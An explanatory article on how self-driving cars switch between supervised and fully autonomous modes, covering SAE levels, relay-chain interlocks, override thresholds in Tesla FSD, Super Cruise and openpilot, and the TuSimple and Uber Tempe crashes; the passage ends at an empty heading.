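# Mode interlocks and human override in self-driving vehicles

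## What separates supervised from fully autonomous driving?

A driving automation system is the hardware and software that steers a car and controls its speed over long stretches of road. Some of these systems need a person to watch the road all the time, while others do all the driving and everyone in the car is a passenger. Manufacturers now want to put both in one car, which gives the steering wheel and pedals two conflicting functions.

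When the person in the driver's seat pulls the wheel while the automation is steering, how the car should respond depends largely on what that person's job is at that moment. If they are supervising the system at 60 miles an hour on a motorway and pull a few degrees to the left to avoid a lump of tyre it missed, the car should yield at once. If the car is driving fully autonomously, the same pull could come from someone who has been asleep for twenty minutes and has rolled over against the wheel, and obeying it would steer the car into the next lane. A force sensor in the steering column may give the same reading in both cases, so that reading alone is not enough to determine the right response.

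### The driving task and the people around it

Most of the vocabulary for those jobs comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Engineers call the document J3016, and it is the source of phrases like "Level 2". The April 2021 edition is still the latest. Work on a revision of the joint international version began in August 2023, according to the project entry from DIN, the German standards institute, titled *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

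The driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task") covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing the destination, route or departure time, so a person who tells a robotaxi where to go is not driving.

Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and sometimes a mapped area. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

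The "fallback" is the required response when a part fails or the car is about to leave that domain. It may end with a person driving on, or with the car in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" is relative, so pulling onto the shoulder qualifies, and stopping in the lane can also qualify in some circumstances.

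People in the car can have one of three roles. A driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, and someone supervising a Level 2 system counts as a driver even while the system steers. A fallback-ready user does not have to watch the road but must be qualified and able to drive. They must respond to a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in J3016) or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this readiness to noticing a ringing telephone, which a person can do without watching it. A passenger has no part in operating the vehicle.

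The levels of driving automation depend on how the driving task is divided between the person and the system. At Level 2, or supervised mode, the system steers and controls speed but recognises only some hazards, so the driver has to watch for the rest. At Level 3, or conditional mode, the system performs the whole driving task within its domain while a fallback-ready user stands by. At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, and Level 5 removes the limits on the domain. People usually use "fully autonomous driving" to mean Levels 4 and 5, but SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because some people reserve it for Level 5 and others apply it to every level.

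The table condenses the roles that SAE International assigns at the three levels that matter most for override.

| | Level 2 (supervised mode) | Level 3 (conditional mode) | Level 4 (fully autonomous mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who handles failures | The driver, immediately | The fallback-ready user, after a takeover request or an obvious fault | The system, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition |
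| What the system does when a person asks for control | Disengages immediately | Disengages immediately | May delay; disengages only once a driver is driving or the car has reached a minimal risk condition |

### Why Level 3 lets go at once and Level 4 may wait

At Level 3, the system does all of the driving, yet it must release control as soon as the user asks. This is because the fallback-ready user may have to act on a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part, and cannot do so if the system keeps control. This reason does not apply at Level 4, where the design does not rely on the user for anything.

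A Level 4 system may delay handing over control, either to smooth the handover or to avoid creating a hazard. SAE International suggests that a motorway system in a tight bend might hand over gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully back in the task. In a high-speed convoy with small gaps, the system might first move the car out of the convoy, since a human may be unable to drive safely that close to the vehicle ahead. According to the same document, a manufacturer may also design a Level 4 or 5 system so that the person cannot take over at all when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its operating domain, in order to reduce crash risk.

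J3016 is a classification that, by its own account, imposes no requirements, and it does not determine what the law allows. It also doesn't specify how long a system may delay handing control to the driver. A half-second blend from system to driver and a refusal that lasts until the car has parked both fit Level 4.

A level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what the manufacturer expects of the person. Nobody measures it on the road, and it does not change with the person's behaviour. SAE International still classes someone who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat with a Level 3 system engaged as the fallback-ready user. A Level 3 car that used only this role to decide whether to hand over control would therefore hand it to the sleeping person as soon as their elbow moved the wheel.

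A prototype Level 4 system is still classified as Level 4 when a safety driver supervises it throughout a test. That driver needs the wheel to release instantly, as it does in supervised mode, whatever Level 4 permits. A designer deciding how the wheel should behave therefore has to consider the operating mode and what the person is actually doing, as well as the system's level.

### Vehicles with two modes and vehicles with one

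Automation levels apply to individual features, so one car can have features at several levels. SAE International describes a car with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The person behind the wheel can change from driver to fallback-ready user and back as the active feature changes.

A dual-mode vehicle can make complete trips either driverless, within its domain, or with a human driver at the controls. A car that drives itself only on motorways does not qualify, even at Level 4, because somebody has to drive it to and from the motorway. J3016 calls that car a "conventional vehicle", even though its driver may be allowed to sleep between junctions. The distinction matters less for override, since both cars have working controls in front of a person who is sometimes a passenger.

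Other vehicles are designed for driverless use on every trip. J3016 calls these "ADS-dedicated vehicles", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Their makers can leave out the steering wheel and pedals, or fit them but make them inoperative in normal use, an option SAE International explicitly mentions. A human may need these controls to drive the vehicle around a depot, deal with a failure, or get it through a temporary situation outside the conditions it was designed for. Passengers who cannot steer may still have a way to demand a stop, such as an emergency lever.

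A passenger therefore learns little from seeing a steering wheel. It may work at all times, only in one mode, or only for the operator's staff.

### Interlocks, overrides and the two errors

J3016 does not define the words that describe how a car enforces these differences, and people use some of them loosely.

A **mode interlock** is hardware or software that permits a mode, a change of mode or a control input only when set conditions hold. Engineers build interlocks from relays, software states, or both. The levels already imply a simple interlock, because Level 3 and Level 4 features must prevent their own engagement outside the operational design domain. **Lockout** is the state in which an interlock stops the steering wheel and pedals from affecting the vehicle.

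An **override** is human steering, braking or accelerating that takes precedence over the system's command. A **disengagement** occurs when the person or the system switches off automated driving. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone. For example, a driver who presses the accelerator to close a gap while the system keeps steering overrides it without disengaging it. A system that shuts down after a camera fault disengages without an override. A disengagement is inadvertent when a person switches the system off by accident, such as by bumping the wheel with a knee.

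Any car that has to judge human input can go wrong in two ways. It can accept input that it should have refused, as when the sleeper's weight turns the wheel. Or it can refuse input that it should have accepted, as when the driver has seen the debris and the car steers on into it. A little arithmetic shows how the two errors pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability that a given input is one the car ought to obey. Let *A* be the expected harm from accepting a bad input, and *R* the expected harm from refusing a good one. Accepting does less harm on average when

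(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If refusing a good input is ten times as harmful as accepting a bad one, the car should obey any input with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold rises to 10 in 11. These numbers are illustrative, and the real values of *A* and *R* will vary with speed, traffic and the size of the input.

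Supervised mode is near the low bar. The driver is the only fallback, which makes *R* large, and is supposed to be watching, which makes *p* high. In fully autonomous mode both should fall, because the system handles its own failures and the person may be asleep, drunk or frightened. How far *R* falls depends on how often the system is wrong when the passenger is right, which a manufacturer cannot settle by declaring the system Level 4.

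Raising the threshold for treating driver input as an override prevents more accidental overrides, but it also makes the car ignore more deliberate ones. Lowering it has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the car needs better evidence of whether the input is deliberate, such as whether the person is gripping the wheel and looking at the road.

### What is on the road in late 2026

The best-known supervised system for consumers is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). Tesla's driver-assistance software has 1.7 million paying users worldwide, according to a Chinese news site's account of the company's December shareholder meeting (凤凰网, 2026, *特斯拉2026年股东大会*). It is approved in nine EU countries, always with a supervising driver (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident"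 Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with no human responsible for driving. Waymo operates commercially in eight US states, by Ehsan's count. Tesla started its own service in Texas in mid-2025 with the Model Y, a production car with a steering wheel and pedals. By November 2026, the service covered parts of eight cities in two states, according to Schock (2026), a German report that relies on other outlets for its details. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver.

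Robotaxis without steering wheels have only just entered commercial service in the United States. On 30 July 2026, federal regulators cleared Zoox, an Amazon company, to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats, once it also had state and local approval. The clearance limits the number of vehicles, but *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (ABC News, 2026) gives the cap as 2,500 over two years, while *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) gives it as 2,500 a year. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in September.

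Tesla also plans to sell "a few" Cybercabs to individuals in December. The car has no manual controls, so nobody inside can override it by mistake or drive it out of trouble. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do so is unfinished, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

Cars that people already own are the harder case. On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that owners would add their vehicles to Tesla's managed fleet, so the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates.

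Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has since been more optimistic. On 16 November he wrote that trials with customers' cars might start in December, and on 3 December he told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". The second statement is a personal forecast, not company guidance or a regulator's approval. Musk said in April 2019 that customers' cars could work as robotaxis from 2020, so his dates deserve some scepticism.

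If the plan goes ahead, though, a Model Y in the programme will be a dual-mode vehicle. Its owner could supervise it on the way to work, and an hour later it could be carrying strangers, with the wheel and pedals still in place.

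## How does a car change modes and keep them apart?

A car can switch between a human driver and a computer only if both can operate the same steering, brakes and motor. In an older car, a steel shaft links the steering wheel to the front wheels, and fluid carries the force of the driver's foot to the brakes. Drive-by-wire gives a computer a way to operate these controls. An electrical signal specifies how much to steer or brake, and a motor or hydraulic cylinder supplies the force. The signal can come from a sensor on the pedal or from a computer.

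A motor that steers a self-driving vehicle can interfere with a human driver if it stays connected during manual driving. In October 2005, five driverless vehicles finished the Grand Challenge, a US military competition over a course of more than a hundred miles. Norris, Allard and colleagues (2015), in *Systems and Methods for Switching Between Autonomous and Manual Operation*, a patent held by Deere and iRobot, point out that a person trying to steer such a vehicle might meet unnatural and sometimes dangerous resistance from the robot's motor. Their design uses electromagnetic clutches to engage the motors for autonomous driving and disengage them for manual driving.

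*System for Switching Control of an Autonomous Vehicle* (Letwin and Jones, 2017), a patent that Uber filed in March 2016, describes an electrical switch between modes. The switch connects either the manual controls or the computer to the equipment that moves the steering, brakes, gears and throttle. Both sets of signals can have the same format, so this equipment cannot distinguish a human driver from a computer, and only the switch keeps the modes apart.

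### Four states

The switch follows a state machine, a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them. Letwin and Jones use four.

- **Manual.** Only the steering wheel, pedals and gear selector have any effect, and pressing the "engage" button does nothing. The only way out is to pull up a separate "enable" button, which moves the car to the check state.
- **Check.** The person still drives while the controller tests whether each module, such as the one for braking, can safely take over its function. If they all can, the car moves to standby. If one cannot, or the person pushes the enable button back down, the car returns to manual.
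- **Standby.** The person still drives, and a light shows that the automation is ready. Pressing the engage button starts autonomous driving, and pushing the enable button down returns the car to manual.
- **Autonomous.** The computer drives. The car returns to manual if the person pushes the enable button down or uses any of the driving controls, or if the controller detects a fault in a module.

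Standby prevents the automation from taking over the moment the checks finish, when the person may not expect it. The autonomous state leads only to manual, so nobody can re-engage the system after a fault without repeating the checks. Any use of the controls ends the autonomous state, so the design suits supervised mode despite the patent's name for that state.

Uber's test cars had a similar two-step procedure. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes an operator pulling up a red knob and then pushing a silver button. The report does not connect this procedure to the patent, so the circuit may have been different. Unlike the system in the patent, Uber's would engage only on a route the company had already mapped, and unfastening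 the seat belt disengaged it immediately. On the night of the crash, the operator took control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, and re-engaged it ten seconds later.

### The relay chain

Letwin and Jones build the readiness check into a physical circuit. Pulling up the enable button connects a power source to a line that runs through six units in turn: the drive-by-wire controller, then the modules for braking, steering, gear shifting, throttle and auxiliary functions such as lights. Each unit has relays, which are electrically operated switches, and closes them only if it is ready. At the far end a latch, a circuit that detects and stores the state of the line, permits autonomous driving only if the voltage has made it all the way through. In logical form,

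enabled = *E* AND *r*₁ AND *r*₂ AND … AND *r*₆,

where *E* is true when the enable button is up and each *r* is true when that unit is ready. A module counts as ready if its software works, it can communicate with the other units, and the person is not using the control it would take over. *Drive-by-wire control system* (2020), a companion patent, claims the same chain as part of a device that could replace the gear selector of an ordinary car.

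The relays are spring-loaded to open when they lose power. Each unit has two relays on parallel lines, and the latch needs voltage on both lines, so one relay that sticks shut cannot keep the automation enabled by itself. If each relay has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking shut, and the two fail independently, the chance that both stick is 1 in a million. A shared cause, such as water in the housing, would raise that chance.

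The chain also makes the automation less available. If each of six units is ready 99.9% of the time, all six are ready together about 99.4% of the time. That loss seems acceptable in a car that someone can drive by hand.

A second set of relays carries the driving signals. At rest, these relays connect the manual controls to the car. When the latch sends an activation signal, they disconnect the manual controls and connect the computer.

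Suppose the brake module's software has crashed and the driver pulls up the enable button. Voltage reaches the drive-by-wire controller, which is working, so it closes its relays and passes the voltage on. The brake module fails its check and leaves its relays open, so no voltage reaches the steering module or anything after it. The latch therefore detects no voltage, and the ready light stays off. If the driver presses the engage button, nothing happens. The car returns to manual and the other units reset, so the next attempt starts from the beginning. Resting a foot on the brake pedal would also prevent the system from engaging, because the module would register it as manual braking.

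The same crash has a larger effect if it happens on the road while the computer is driving. A monitoring circuit withdraws the brake module's ready signal, its relays open, and the latch loses its voltage. The latch then drops the activation signal to every module, so the steering, throttle, gears and brakes all revert to manual control, even though only the brakes had a fault. This is sensible if the driver is attentive, because driving the whole car is probably easier than sharing control with a computer that can no longer operate the brakes.

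### When there is no driver to fall back on

An open relay is a safe default only if someone is ready to drive. In a driverless car, it connects the steering and brakes to a wheel and pedal that nobody is using. At 60 miles an hour, the car would travel about 27 metres every second with no one in control. A passenger who knocked the gear selector could trigger the same handover, even without a fault.

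Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written with the truck maker Scania, points out that manufacturers usually rely on the human driver to handle failures they did not anticipate, and that automation removes this driver. Uber's test cars still relied on a human operator. When the car was about to leave the mapped area, the system alerted the operator early and began to slow the car if the operator did not respond. For a sudden failure, the NTSB describes only a sound at the moment of disengagement.

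In a fully autonomous car, a fault must lead by default to a minimal risk condition, not to manual control. This requires redundant actuators, which give the car a second way to steer and brake, with its own electronics and power supply. If the first set fails, the second has to keep the car under control until it stops. Switching to manual driving is then a separate transition that an authorised person has to request.

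The backup has to work only for as long as the stop takes. If it fails at a rate of λ per hour and the stop takes *T* hours, the chance of losing it before the car has stopped is about λ*T*. For example, an illustrative failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour and a 36-second stop give a chance of 1 in a million. This estimate holds only if the backup was working when the first set failed and the two have no common weakness. The car therefore has to keep testing its backup during the trip and treat losing it as a reason to stop.

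Such a car can still use a relay chain before it sets off, because refusing to engage self-driving mode with a faulty brake module only delays the trip. It needs a different response only for faults that occur while it is moving.

### The two designs as transition tables

A guard is a condition that must hold before a transition can happen. The first table follows Letwin and Jones. Their check covers only the vehicle's own equipment, so the table adds guards for speed, the seat, the driver and the operational design domain. The second table sketches the alternative for fully autonomous mode and is not any manufacturer's specification.

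**Supervised mode: a fault returns control to the driver**

| Transition | Trigger | Guards |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to check | Person pulls up the enable button | Driver's seat occupied and belt fastened |
| Check to standby | Every module reports ready | Speed, road and weather within the operational design domain |
| Standby to supervised | Person presses the engage button | All earlier guards still hold; driver is watching the road |
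| Check or standby to manual | Person pushes the enable button down, or a guard fails | None |
| Supervised to manual | Driver uses the controls or pushes the enable button down, or a fault occurs | None |

**Fully autonomous mode: a fault leads to a stop**

| Transition | Trigger | Guards |
|---|---|---|
| Parked to fully autonomous | Authorised request | Speed zero; whole trip within the operational design domain; both sets of actuators ready; driver's seat may be empty |
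| Fully autonomous to stopping | Fault, or approaching limit of the operational design domain | None |
| Stopping to minimal risk condition | Car comes to rest | Brakes hold the car still |
| Minimal risk condition to manual | Separate authorised request | Speed zero; seat occupied and belt fastened; person awake and able to drive; manual controls working |
| Fully autonomous to manual while moving | Deliberate request, if the manufacturer allows it | Speed below a set limit; seat occupied; person has shown readiness for several seconds; no hazard close ahead |

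In supervised mode, the car can return to manual control without meeting any conditions first. In fully autonomous mode, it can begin a stop without meeting any conditions, but it must meet the most conditions to switch to manual control.

A dual-mode vehicle contains both tables, so safety depends on its record of which mode is active. If a memory error made a driverless car follow the first table, the next fault would make the car hand control to a driver who isn't there. A designer can reduce this risk by allowing changes between supervised and fully autonomous mode only while the car is parked, and by storing the mode in two independent computers. If the computers disagree on the road, the car could start slowing down but still accept a driver's input, which would be tolerable in either mode.

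### Locking, disconnecting or removing the controls

The second table applies only if turning the wheel does not by itself change the mode. A manufacturer can build a lockout in several ways, though whether a fully autonomous car should ignore its occupants is a separate question.

The cheapest way to block a person's input during self-driving is software that ignores signals from the controls. This works well for the accelerator, which is just a sensor in most modern cars. It works less well for a steering wheel connected to the road wheels by a shaft, because the steering motor has to push back against the person, and a hard enough pull still turns the car. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis have such a shaft, so a steering lockout in them would have this weakness. A single software fault can also let a sleeping passenger's input through, or keep ignoring the driver after the car has returned to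 manual.

Uber's patent describes a hardware lockout, in which relays physically disconnect the manual controls' signals. Faulty driving software cannot let those signals through while the relays stay closed, but a loss of power releases the lockout, as Letwin and Jones intended.

Steer-by-wire removes the shaft between the steering wheel and the road wheels, as in Tesla's Cybertruck, on sale since late 2023. The steering wheel can stay still while the road wheels turn, and a passenger who grabs it isn't pulling against the car's steering. Electronics still control whether the car responds to the steering wheel, so a single fault there can wrongly connect or disconnect it. The driver also has no mechanical backup in manual mode, so without redundancy, one failed sensor, motor or power supply could stop the steering wheel from working.

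A manufacturer can also remove the controls or put them out of reach. In 2025 the start-up Tensor announced a car for private owners with a steering wheel that folds away in fully autonomous mode, while the Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi have no steering wheel. With no wheel within reach, a passenger cannot steer even if the software fails. The most likely single fault in a folding wheel is a jam. If the wheel jams while stowed, nobody can drive the car by hand. If it jams while extended, the car has to stay out of fully autonomous mode or rely on one of the other lockouts.

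Removing the controls altogether makes most sense where the automation and its backup can handle nearly everything, including being stuck.

### Choosing a mode by expected utility

Fixed guards take no account of how much better one mode is than another. A driver who barely passes the readiness test gets the car, even if the automation would have coped well for another ten seconds. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, propose comparing the modes directly. Their system scores each mode *d* by its expected utility over the next few seconds:

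ψ(*d*) = ∫∫ *u*(*d*, *z*, *Y*, θ, *g*) *p*(*Y*, θ | *D*) d*Y* dθ.

Here *z* is the planned path, *Y* is what happens on the road, θ is the driver's state, *g* describes the current operating conditions, and *D* is all the data so far. The function *u* combines safety, comfort, travel time and similar goals into one number. The formula averages that number over possible futures, weighting each by its probability.

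The comparison matters most when the car is likely to leave its operational design domain. If manual driving has the higher expected utility, the system issues a takeover request. If autonomous driving does, the system enters an emergency mode and stops the car, because the automation is about to reach its limits and the driver would do worse. The system also enters this mode if the driver takes over and then performs too poorly. The mode lasts until the car has stopped, as in the second table.

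The weak point is θ. No sensor measures attention directly, so the system has to infer it from signs such as blinking, gaze and head position. In the simulation that Ríos Insua and colleagues built, a driver who is aware on a clear road has a 15% chance of being distracted in the next time step. The highest blink reading occurs 70% of the time when the driver is distracted and 10% of the time when aware. After one such reading, Bayes' rule gives the probability of distraction as

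(0.15 × 0.7) / (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 0.55.

A second high reading in a row raises the probability that the driver is distracted to about 0.91. The simulated system withholds manual control only above 0.9. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it issues a warning but still hands over control, so after a single high reading it could give the car to a driver who is more likely distracted than not.

These estimates also assume that the system has the correct probabilities for blinking and attention. A real car would have to get them from experiments on other people, and its own driver might blink differently. An error in these probabilities can reverse the decision. Suppose manual driving is worth +1 with an aware driver and −9 with a distracted one, and staying autonomous is worth −1. Manual driving is then better only if the probability of distraction is below 20%. A system that estimates 10% when the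 true probability is 40% will hand over control when it should not.

Ríos Insua and colleagues ran their simulation 1,000 times on a single-lane road with rocks and puddles. Every crash happened in manual mode with a distracted driver, and they attribute the crashes to human error. But the simulation's assumptions make that result almost inevitable. The simulated automation always detects a rock three cells ahead, never travels more than three cells per time step, and acts on its decisions immediately, so it has little chance of hitting one. A distracted driver can travel four cells per step, notices rocks only two cells ahead, and reacts a step late.

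In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers made the system slower to raise an alarm about the road and quicker to take control back from a driver who seemed distracted. Crashes and skids fell substantially because the simulated drivers spent less time in control. The results therefore depend heavily on the thresholds, which Ríos Insua and colleagues set by hand, leaving their optimisation to future work. For now, expected utility looks most useful for choosing among transitions that fixed guards already permit. Letting the score overrule a guard such as "the driver's seat is occupied" would be hard to justify.

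### TuSimple, April 2022: an old command

On 6 April 2022 a self-driving truck made by TuSimple, with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard, swerved left on a highway in Arizona and hit a concrete barrier. The safety driver took over the steering in time to limit the damage to a scuffed tyre and a broken radar unit. The two people had tried to engage the self-driving system before anyone had initialised its computer. In its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, TuSimple called this "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error", according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022).

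According to the Wall Street Journal's account of an internal TuSimple report it obtained, the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the system should have erased. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that blaming human error alone was misleading, and named safeguards that would have prevented the crash. They said the system should not engage unless it is working properly, and the truck should not obey commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old or ever turn that sharply at 65 miles an hour.

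The first safeguard is the check state in Uber's patent, where pressing "engage" has no effect if the system isn't ready. The second applies to each command as well as to the mode. A truck that accepted only commands up to 0.02 seconds old would have rejected this one, which was 150 seconds old. The third safeguard would have helped even if the other two had failed.

Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that TuSimple maintained the truck's Level 4 system "was not in operation" during the 30 seconds before the impact. Asked on the same form whether the automation was engaged, the company answered "Unknown". But according to the internal account, a command from the automated system turned the wheels. An interlock that controls only the official mode can fail to block such a command, so it also has to control which computer can move the steering.

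TuSimple's chief executive called the crash "an incident with a correctable flaw" (FreightWaves, *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*), and the company added automatic system checks. The federal truck safety agency later closed its investigation without a penalty (FreightWaves, *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*).

### Tempe, March 2018: a safety function switched off with the mode

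The change of mode in the Tempe crash worked as Uber intended, which was part of the problem. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. Its investigators also examined what the car's own equipment could have done.

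Volvo had fitted the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were active when a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and would probably have interfered with each other. They also said Volvo had not designed the brake module to prioritize between commands from the emergency braking and Uber's computer if it received both.

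Uber's system did not fully replace the safety functions it had switched off. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had included this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in. By the end of the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. It was not designed to brake hard just to lessen an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

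Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own systems active, varying how the woman walked. Automatic braking, starting 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. This is good evidence that the braking would have helped, but the exact count is less certain. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the maximum speed at which its pedestrian braking was meant to work.

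Switching off Volvo's systems was the simplest way for Uber to prevent two computers from sending conflicting brake commands. Braking commands are easier to reconcile than steering commands, however, because a brake module can follow whichever request is stronger. Following the stronger request causes more false alarms, since either system can then stop the car on its own. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also changed its software to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact.

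## How does supervised mode recognise a driver's override?

In Uber's patent, any use of the driving controls ends autonomous driving. Production cars need to be more selective, because drivers usually want the system to carry on when they rest a hand on the wheel, tug it to show they are awake, or press the accelerator when the car is slow at a junction.

Cars sort these movements with thresholds, which can apply to several quantities. During its 2016 investigation of Tesla, NHTSA asked in *PE16007 Q7* what driver input cancels a car's automatic emergency braking. It requested the brake pedal's travel, speed and pressure, and the steering wheel's force, displacement and rate of angle change. A designer can also require the input to last for a minimum time.

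### The brake

The brake is the easiest control to interpret. A supervising driver has no reason to rest a foot on it, so a press almost always means they want the car to slow down. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its US owner's manual, lists pressing the brake first among the ways to disengage FSD and gives no minimum force or pedal travel. Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system for mapped roads, also switches off when the driver brakes.

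Pressing the brake cancels FSD once a Tesla is moving, but in Park, a brief press confirms that the driver wants FSD to start. The system therefore has to use the car's current state to determine how to respond to the pedal.

The most detailed public rules come from openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners run on a device added to an ordinary car. According to *Safety*, a page by its developer, comma.ai, the driver must always be able to retake control immediately by stepping on the brake or pressing the cancel button. An older comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, describes a small circuit board, called the panda, that sits between the driving software and the car's internal network. The panda stores a variable, "controls_allowed", and passes on steering and speed commands only while that variable is true. Pressing the brake makes it false. The neural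 network that drives the car runs elsewhere, so a fault in it cannot keep commands flowing after the driver has braked.

*Prohibited Safety Modifications*, from the developers of sunnypilot (a modified version of openpilot), forbids speed control from resuming by itself when the driver releases the brake. Otherwise a driver who had braked for a pedestrian could release the pedal and find the car accelerating.

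### The accelerator

A driver who presses the accelerator usually wants more speed and is happy for the system to keep steering, so Tesla leaves FSD on. In its US manual, Tesla suggests pressing the accelerator lightly when the car hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light. Super Cruise also stays on while the driver accelerates.

The Netherlands edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* warns that while the driver presses the accelerator, the car may not brake for obstacles, hold its lane in bends or give way to pedestrians. The display still shows the system as active, although the driver has taken over more than control of the car's speed.

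comma.ai has changed its mind about this pedal. In an early version of openpilot, pressing either pedal disengaged the system. The later post kept that as the default but offered a setting to allow acceleration, because Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot already did. The current rule names only the brake and the cancel button as inputs that must return control.

### The steering wheel

Steering is the hardest input to interpret. In most cars the sensor is a torsion bar, a short metal rod in the steering column that twists slightly when the driver's hands and the steering motor turn its ends by different amounts. The twist gives the torque, or turning force, in newton metres (Nm), but does not show whether the driver or the motor caused it. If the motor turns the wheel into a bend while the driver only holds on, the sensor registers torque just as it would if the driver had pulled.

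Even a small force can produce considerable torque on the steering wheel. A hand hanging from one side of the wheel with a weight of one kilogram, 19 centimetres from the centre, produces about 1.9 Nm.

Tesla disengages FSD when the driver applies "turning force" to the wheel, but its manuals don't specify how much. The car also asks the driver to apply "slight" turning force to show they are paying attention if the cabin camera cannot see their hands and arms clearly. The driver therefore has to apply enough force to pass this check but not enough to disengage FSD, and has to learn both limits by feel.

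Super Cruise pauses when the driver steers, and a light bar on the wheel turns blue. When the driver has centred the car and let go, the system resumes and the bar turns green. In openpilot, a nudge of the wheel can instruct the system to start a lane change, according to *Limitations*, another comma.ai page.

| Input | Tesla FSD | GM Super Cruise | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Switches off | Switches off | Must return control immediately |
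| Accelerator | Stays on; driver controls speed | Stays on; driver controls speed | Formerly switched off; the current rule no longer requires it |
| Steering | Switches off | Pauses, then resumes | Driver can overpower weak steering; a nudge can start a lane change |

Some systems only partly switch off. In older Teslas, steering by hand cancelled Autosteer, the lane-centring feature, but left cruise control running, which a driver might not notice.

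### Limiting how hard the computer steers

A car doesn't need to detect overrides as reliably if its driver can overpower the steering motor. An electric steering motor can be stronger than a person's arms, so this works only if software or the motor's own controller limits its torque.

comma.ai's second main rule is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. Following two international standards for driver assistance, it limits steering so that the car needs at least 0.9 seconds of maximum effort to move one metre sideways. With constant sideways acceleration *a*, the distance after *t* seconds is ½*at*², so the limit corresponds to

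*a* = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared,

or about a quarter of gravity. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. In the worst case openpilot's limit would let it reach the line in about 0.85 seconds. A driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road can probably catch that, while one who is looking at a phone probably can't. comma.ai accordingly calls an alert driver necessary.

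Early openpilot rules also limited how fast steering torque could build up. In Toyotas, it could not rise from zero to its maximum in less than 1.5 seconds, which gave the driver time to feel the start of a wrong turn.

*Torque Interceptor 2*, a hobby add-on by moretorques that gives openpilot stronger steering, reduces the computer's maximum torque as the driver pushes harder. The driver feels the resistance fade without having to cross any threshold.

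*A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018) tested lane-keeping torques of 1, 2 and 3 Nm on eighteen drivers in their twenties. It went no higher because, according to earlier studies, drivers felt overwhelmed above 3 Nm and struggled to override the system. On a wheel with a 19-centimetre radius, 3 Nm is a force of about 16 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 1.6-kilogram bag. Most adults can push much harder than that, but a driver overriding the system has to push against a moving wheel and then steer accurately when it gives way.

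### A low threshold and a high one

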